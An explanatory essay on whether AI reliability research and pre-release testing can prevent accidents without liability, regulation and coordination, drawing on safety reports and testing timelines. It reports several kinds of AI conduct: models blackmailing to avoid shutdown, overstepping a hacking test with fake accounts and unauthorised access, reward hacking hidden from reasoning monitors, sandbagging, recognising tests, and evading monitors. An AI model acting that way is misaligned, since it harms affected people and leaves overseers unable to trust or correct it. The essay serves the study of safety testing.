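# Can research and testing prevent AI accidents without liability, regulation and coordination?

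## Accidents, misuse and structural risk, and the remedy proposed for each

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend. For example, a self-driving car might misread the road and hit someone, a medical chatbot might invent a drug dose, or a software agent asked to tidy a database might wipe it. The usual remedy is for engineers to make the system more reliable and test it before release. But the companies that would do this work compete with each other, often on speed. Testing takes time and money, and the safer product is sometimes less capable. It is therefore unclear whether research and testing can prevent accidents by themselves or also need liability, regulation or agreements among developers.

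Writers on AI policy commonly sort AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, and each category has become associated with a different remedy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that analysts divided the risks into accidents and misuse, and argued that a structural perspective was also needed.

In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This is an example of accident risk, since nobody wanted the cars to enter those areas. The remedy for such accidents is engineering. Researchers try to make systems robust, so that they do not fail badly in new circumstances, and interpretable,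 so that people can see why they act as they do.

Misuse differs from accidents because the system does what its user asks, such as faking a politician's voice or automating a phishing campaign. The usual remedy is to keep the capability away from people who would abuse it and to punish those who do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, proposes vetting users, monitoring what they do, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

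Structural risk can arise even when no AI system malfunctions and no one misuses one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if the AI worked perfectly and played no part in the fighting. No single engineer or government can remove such a danger, so the usual remedy is treaties, norms and institutions that change many actors' behaviour together.

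Later work has kept the pairing of risks with remedies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, nearly the same scheme. Shah and colleagues go further and define their categories by which remedies fit. They split what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call accidents into mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm, and misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Both count as accidents because the developer intended neither. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering practices to make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely, "[a]s long as we continue to apply these to AI systems as well", and do not discuss mistakes further. They make an exception for military applications, where competitive pressure could lead to deployment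 despite the risks. Most of the disagreement about accidents is over how far that exception extends.

### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted the engineering but objected that the accident view is too narrow. A harm has a chain of causes, and the accident view covers only the last of them, the system that behaved unexpectedly, just as the misuse view covers only the person who abused the system. Policymakers then focus on that last cause, and the obvious remedies are more careful engineers and more robust algorithms.

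They then ask what produced the last cause before an accident. Managers, investors and rivals put pressure on engineers as they decide how much to test, which safeguards to leave on and when to ship. The main example is the 2018 Uber crash, in which engineers had switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that if one engineer or company became more careful while the pressures on them stayed the same, the level of risk would hardly change in many situations. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Technical investments and changes are therefore "not sufficient by themselves", and the pressures have to change as well. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change them through regulation and liability, though regulators often lack the money and expertise.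 Competing countries have no authority above them to do the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

The influence of incentives on safety decisions is well documented outside AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They argue that people inside the organisations usually knew of the hazard beforehand, but that social, political and economic factors kept the organisations from acting on it. At Boeing, they write, business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. These cases are good evidence that such pressures can override safety concerns,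 but weaker evidence of how often they do, because a collection of disasters leaves out projects where people faced the same pressures and ran the tests anyway.

The counterfactual argument is weaker. The avalanche comparison fits a single catastrophe that any of several developers could set off. If ten developers each have an independent 30% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is about 97%, and making one of them perfectly safe lowers it only to about 96%. Robotaxi collisions, however, add up. If one of ten equally large and equally accident-prone companies stops having them, a tenth of the collisions disappear, at least as long as its customers don't switch to a more reckless rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that more and better engineers might have helped at Uber. Their evidence supports the claim that better engineering is not sufficient to prevent accidents,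 but not the claim that it makes no difference.

Incentives can sit behind an accident as easily as behind a war, and this means that structural risk is not really a separate box. Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, call it a perspective one can take on any risk. The same crash can be an accident when one looks at the software and structural when one looks at why the software shipped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise lists competition as an amplifier of the other risks and gives it no category of its own. Some of the experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists who could revise their answers after reading each other's comments, reason the same way. One wrote of having changed scores on reflection, because quite severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", corner-cutting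 on safety among them. That is one panellist's judgment, of course, and no measurement. (Some critics would drop the word "accident" altogether.)

### Technical, institutional and competitive remedies

If an accident has causes at several points along a chain, remedies can also be applied at several points. A technical remedy is research, engineering or testing that makes a system less likely to fail. Besides testing, Shah and colleagues mention shields, which check each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect, and staged deployment, which moves a system into higher-stakes settings only as engineers find and fix its faults.

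An institutional remedy is a law, liability rule, regulator, insurer or auditor that changes what developers must do or pay. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) uses a similar but broader term, "institutional mechanisms", for processes that shape the incentives of people who develop AI, make their behaviour more transparent, or make it possible to hold them accountable. The term is broader because it includes voluntary steps towards transparency, such as better documentation.

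A competitive remedy is an agreement or common rule that binds every competing developer at once and removes the gain from cutting safety. Court damages make an accident more expensive for the company that causes it, but they don't change when its rivals release their systems. If all the leading developers test for the same eight weeks, none of them falls behind by testing. A law requiring those eight weeks would be an institutional remedy with a competitive effect, so the two kinds overlap. In every case, the tests still have to find the faults, and institutions can't ensure that by requiring developers to run them.

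### Nothing, less, or not enough

People who say that technical remedies won't do on their own may mean any of three things, with "institutions" standing for both institutional and competitive remedies:

- Technical remedies achieve nothing without institutions.
- Technical remedies achieve less without institutions than with them.
- Technical remedies achieve enough only with institutions.

Few people say outright that research and testing achieve nothing, but some come close. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, in an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, writes that methods for programming safety into AI models "merely offer a safety veneer". He thinks harm comes from the way models interact with people and their surroundings, which work on the model alone does not address. This argument has little to do with competition, and if he is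 right, a law that forced every company to use those methods would not help much either.

The AI researcher David Krueger reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. If it improves enough to be useful, the incentive to deploy it rises sharply, even though it still isn't trustworthy. The developer collects the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. On this account, partial technical success can leave people worse off than no success.

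Both arguments concern the most serious failures of frontier models and are hard to apply to accidents in general. One safeguard that a company adopted on its own initiative, and that prevented more harm than it led to, is enough to refute "nothing" as a general claim.

It is much easier to accept that research and testing achieve less without liability, regulation and coordination. This is true wherever a developer skips a worthwhile test that a rule would have made it run. The size of the difference is less clear, and in some markets it may be small. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes competition as a possible collective-action problem, in which each developer reasonably cuts evaluation because it expects the others to. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable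 product can all change the outcome.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assert that technical remedies are enough only with institutions, but judging that claim requires a standard for "enough". A power grid, for example, needs a lower failure rate than a film recommender. The claim would be false if technical remedies were enough on their own, or if they fell short even with every institution behind them. Bengio and colleagues report that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. In those settings, a law requiring everyone to use current techniques would still leave too much risk, and a regulator would have to forbid deployment or wait for better research.

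### Efficacy, adoption and offset

A little bookkeeping helps to keep these claims apart:

risk reduction = efficacy × adoption × (1 − offset)

Efficacy is the share of accidents a remedy prevents where developers use it. Adoption is the share of deployments in which they use it. Offset is the share of the resulting gain lost because developers then take more risk. The formula assumes that every deployment carries equal risk. It is meant to separate three questions and is not a result from the literature.

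Suppose a remedy prevents 80% of accidents where developers use it, they use it in half of deployments, and extra risk-taking cancels 30% of the gain. Risk then falls by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 28%. If there were 1,000 accidents a year without the remedy, it would prevent 400 of the 500 in deployments that use it, but extra risk-taking would cause another 120, leaving 720.

"Nothing without institutions" means that the product is zero, because nobody adopts the remedy, it doesn't work, or the offset is 100%. Krueger worries about an offset above 100%, which would make the product negative. "Less" means that institutions could raise adoption or lower the offset. With full adoption, the remedy in the example cuts risk by 56%, and with no offset either, by 80%. Rules about using a remedy cannot push the reduction past its efficacy, so 80% is the limit here. Whether the reduction is "enough"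 depends on the target. The remedy misses a target of 50% unaided but meets it with full adoption, while a target of 90% is out of reach under any rule about using it.

With the same numbers, if more research alone raised the remedy's efficacy to 100% and nothing else changed, the remedy would cut risk by 35%. That is a gain of 7 percentage points, compared with 28 from getting everyone to use the imperfect version. If adoption were high and efficacy low, raising efficacy would reduce risk more than raising adoption.

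Waymo's trouble with school buses looks like such a case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Waymo owns the cars and can update them itself, so poor adoption is unlikely to be the cause. If the update did fail, the problem was efficacy, and a rule requiring Waymo to prove the fix worked before the cars went back on the road might have helped, while one that only required the company to install it would not.

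The 28% reduction assumes that all deployments are equally risky. If the half that use the remedy belong to developers who were already careful, and account for only 20% of accidents, the reduction drops to about 11%. If that half accounts for 80% of accidents, the reduction rises to about 45%. Multiplying separate terms can also mislead. Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers who multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components get a false sense of control, partly because they fail to account for how the components interact. Efficacy, adoption and offset can interact too. For example, a test suite that catches more faults may take longer to run, so fewer developers adopt it.

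## What reliability research and pre-deployment testing achieve when they are carried out

Even a developer with no rivals has to find and fix its model's faults, and how well it does this depends on the state of the research. Researchers have had real successes, but some results that looked like successes did not hold up when someone checked them with a different method.

### Training that carries over to new situations

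In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic then tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. They attribute the behaviour to a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model used software tools on its own.

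Progress was measured with honeypots, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios similar to those in the test, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When they changed the answers so that the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

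Training on three million tokens of "difficult advice" transcripts (a token is a word or part of one) matched the result from 85 million tokens of honeypots. In these transcripts a human user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the model never practises the situation in the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and when the researchers left out that step the rate was 19%.

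Efficacy on the honeypots ranged from about a third to about 95%, depending on the training data. Customers will never meet these honeypots, so the better behaviour matters only if it carries over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Honeypot training did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on difficult advice got the best overall score. Anthropic's products showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The products also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

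Training on the test is therefore harmful, because it lowers the score that would have revealed the underlying fault to the developer and leaves most of that fault in place.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge limits to this success. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic that their audits would miss. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team sounds less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), where he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Researchers can find training that generalizes, but they can't reliably predict which training will,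 so they have to check each time with tests that weren't used in the training.

### A penalty that hid the fault

An accident at Google shows how a fix can make things worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that its designers didn't intend. For example, a model might rewrite a test so that a broken program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

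Over the training run with the penalty, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer, but features of the solutions that tend to go with reward hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Someone who monitored the model only by looking for terms related to hacking would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

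In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. The experiment was small and used a model that Google did not release, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

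### The steps of a pre-release test

Testing has to find the problems that training did not remove. Companies follow roughly the same steps when they test a frontier model before release, though the details differ.

The developer first chooses which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to test. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time than a late one, but it may behave less like the model that customers get. In Google's run, the share of silent shortcuts more than tripled from start to end, so an early test would have been a poor guide to the finished model.

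Evaluators then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. They give it software tools, write better instructions, allow several attempts and often switch off its safeguards. If they skip this step, the model may fail a task only because they asked badly. They also have to consider whether the model is underperforming on purpose, a possibility that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses in its assessment of weapons risks.

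The tests cover both abilities and behaviour. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if it tried or a user made it try. Google tests for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Behaviour tests, such as the honeypots, measure what a model does when it has a choice. A model may do little harm if it has bad tendencies but is weak, or if it is powerful but reliably behaves well.

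A test of a model's abilities sometimes uncovers a fault in its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test found a serious fault, but it also caused an accident, because AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. This was AISI's standard practice at the time, and it has since stopped.

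Developers also bring in outside evaluators, who have less stake in the launch and may try things the company's staff didn't think of. But these evaluators depend on the company for access, and sometimes for permission to publish what they find. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, got extensive private data from Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers outside the company can't check much of the reasoning.

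Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit who may use it, or retrain it. Testing reduces risk only if the results can change this decision and the resulting fix works. If tests reveal 60% of a model's dangerous faults and engineers repair three quarters of those, they remove 45% of the total.

### What time buys

More time lets evaluators run more trials, and statistics gives a rough idea of what those trials are worth. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, find the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

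(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate, p, is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. At this confidence level, evaluators can rule out a failure rate above 1% after 300 clean trials, but they need about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 1,000 failures daily.

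Testing finds common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of AISI's runs, and at that rate ten runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem at least once. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance would be about 0.1%.

If each trial takes an AI agent eight hours to complete and evaluators have enough computers to run 1,000 trials at once, they can finish 21,000 trials in a week. If the agent completes them all without a failure, the evaluators can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 7,000. Three weeks without a failure would lower that limit to 1 in 21,000. Tripling the number of computers would achieve the same result in one week, so evaluators can get this kind of evidence sooner by spending more money.

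Judging test results well is harder than producing them. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 transcripts would need 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore have AI models read most of the transcripts, and the models miss some failures. If a model catches only half of them, finding no failures in n transcripts supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

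The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repetitions add no information, and the evaluators have ruled out only failure rates above 1%.

The trials must also be representative of real use, and a large sample doesn't guarantee this. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have got online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a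 fourth incident, in a transcript missing from that set, so scanning the 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of these found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Evaluators cannot run enough trials to show that the worst accidents are sufficiently unlikely. A 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per use would be unacceptable, and ruling out a 1-in-a-billion chance would take three billion trials without a catastrophe. Evaluators have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the model could cause the catastrophe and whether a monitor would stop it.

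### When a model can recognise a test

All of this depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 uses when it takes the situation to be real, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Evaluators will measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the rate customers will experience. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators more confident in their estimate without correcting the error.

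The possibility that models recognise tests already makes some results hard to interpret. After the AISI incident, both AISI and Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with other models and found it the most aggressive of those tested. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did better, but that the two organisations disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, and so could the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Better training should also improve how the models behave for customers, but if awareness is the reason, some or all of the improvement may not carry over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

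Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test. They can also keep monitoring the model after release, when the situations are real. Reading the reasoning and monitoring both depend on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

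AI models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked monitorability in AISI's pre-deployment tests and found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. These results show what models can do on request and don't show that they would evade a monitor of their own accord. But safeguards that rely on models being unable to do so are becoming less reliable, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as more important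 than ever because alignment remains unsolved. Monitoring can therefore become less effective from one model to the next even if the developer monitors both in the same way.

### What fits into one to three weeks

In one to three weeks, outside evaluators can run their existing tests, try some ways of improving the model's performance on them, and read a sample of the transcripts. That is enough to find common faults and large jumps in ability.

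METR's preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026) illustrates what a quick check can yield. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, but METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on how well the results fitted the trend from earlier models and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information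 from the developer.

New tests take longer to build. Evaluators have to think of tasks hard enough for the model, make sure it can't cheat on them, and usually watch skilled people attempt them to find out how hard they are. They can do much of this before the model arrives, but they have to guess how good it will be, which is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from November, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Long tasks add a delay that more computers can't remove. If a task takes an agent a week, evaluators with three weeks can change the set-up and try again only twice.

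Explaining a strange result can take longer than finding it. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident on August 4, 2026, and AISI and Anthropic published their investigations of the model's alignment more than eleven weeks later, on October 23. The European Union's benchmark of 20 business days for outside evaluators would have been enough time to see the behaviour but probably not to understand it. If evaluators find a serious fault near the end of that period, the developer still has to fix it and the evaluators have to test the new version.

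### Risks that come before the final checkpoint

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception and similar faults, argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late for risks that arise inside the company developing the model. Staff often use a model before its public release, and may let it write code, run experiments or check the work of other models, with access to systems that no customer could reach. A model that tends to sabotage research or break into computers can do so during this period, before a test in the week before release finds the fault.

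A model can do harm while the developer is still building or evaluating it. The fourth incident in Anthropic's search involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

The natural response is to test several checkpoints before employees or automated agents use them. Anthropic has a review process for models before internal deployment. But repeated testing costs more, and each round provides little evidence about the model after months of further training. The argument for testing earlier checkpoints also applies only to some accidents. A medical chatbot that invents a drug dose does its damage after release, so the final checkpoint is the right one to test for that fault.

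### Why METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe, widespread faults that it didn't know about. It also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent catastrophic harm in many of the cases where a model did misbehave.

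In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

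The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company has since promised outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the text, but it did neither.

The reason the risk is low matters as much as the judgment that it is low. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, however good or bad its training and monitoring are, so a clean record is little evidence that either works. As models improve, this protection disappears and safety depends more on training and monitoring.

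That may happen soon. In November METR published a second review of the risks of AI that automates AI research, this time with far more access to Anthropic's private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of July 15, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

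## Reports that AI companies have shortened safety testing

Most of the public evidence that AI developers have cut safety testing concerns OpenAI. Unnamed insiders quoted in newspaper reports describe a sharp fall in testing time between 2023 and 2025. Documents published by AI companies and outside evaluators show that since late 2024 the evaluators have usually had between three days and three weeks with a new model.

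### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, a model it launched that May, into a single week. According to the Sun Journal's reprint, three people, who withheld their names for fear of retaliation, told the Post that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date the company's leaders had chosen. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

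GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for finding out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

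The two sides therefore agree on how long the tests took but disagree about whether that was long enough. In OpenAI's favour, it had a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, it would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, so a bad result could have changed the product without moving the launch date. But the hurry affected OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises the company's leaders, as well as the testers. The team warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

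That week was also only part of the testing. Outside testers had been probing versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of testing periods that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his account suggests the problem was older than that launch but can't confirm what happened during it.

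### Days instead of months for o3

The best-known report is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), whose text Goldbach reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3, while testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

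The sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI also ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints and then released a later version, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice. It had promised to build customised versions of its models, for example by training them further on virology data, to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on the record that skipping such tests could lead companies to underestimate their models' worst risks.

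OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. It described the checkpoints as "basically identical" to the released models. It also said that there was no agreed way to run the customised tests, and that it was confident in its own methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

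The eight sources are well placed to report how much time testers had, but they may know less about why managers chose those deadlines, unless they took part in the decisions. The headline comparison is also between the whole testing period for GPT-4 and the shortest periods for o3. According to miclchen's list, METR worked on o3 for about three weeks. TechCrunch (2025) reported that METR still considered this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model. The fall from six months to three weeks is large, but much smaller than a fall to a few days.

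Other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence, and at least one broadened the claim. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some researchers say that OpenAI no longer rigorously tests for risks such as biological weapons. The Financial Times' narrower claim was about customised versions of the newest models.

Later that month, OpenAI publicly dropped one category of test. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for instance to swing an election, and would address those risks by other means. Automation can speed up testing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped these tests. Whether the change reduced safety depends on how well the replacement measures work. The revised framework also let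 OpenAI relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

### Testing periods from 2024 to 2026

Readers can check the insiders' claims against published testing periods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that two of them had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The table combines its figures with some from miclchen's list and one from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, results and safeguards.

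| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | less than 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
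| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

These figures show that short testing periods are normal at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks in 2025. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's largest models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later. Tracking one evaluator over time is fairer than comparing different evaluators, because a biology test and a deception test need different amounts of time.

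None of the periods in the table reaches the European Union's benchmark of 20 business days, although METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The table leaves out evaluations whose length nobody published. For example, METR (2026) reported in detail on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't give a testing period. If companies are more willing to disclose long periods than short ones, testing periods are shorter overall than the table suggests.

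Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on September 1, 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave comparable US organisations access and did not publicly explain its decision at the time.

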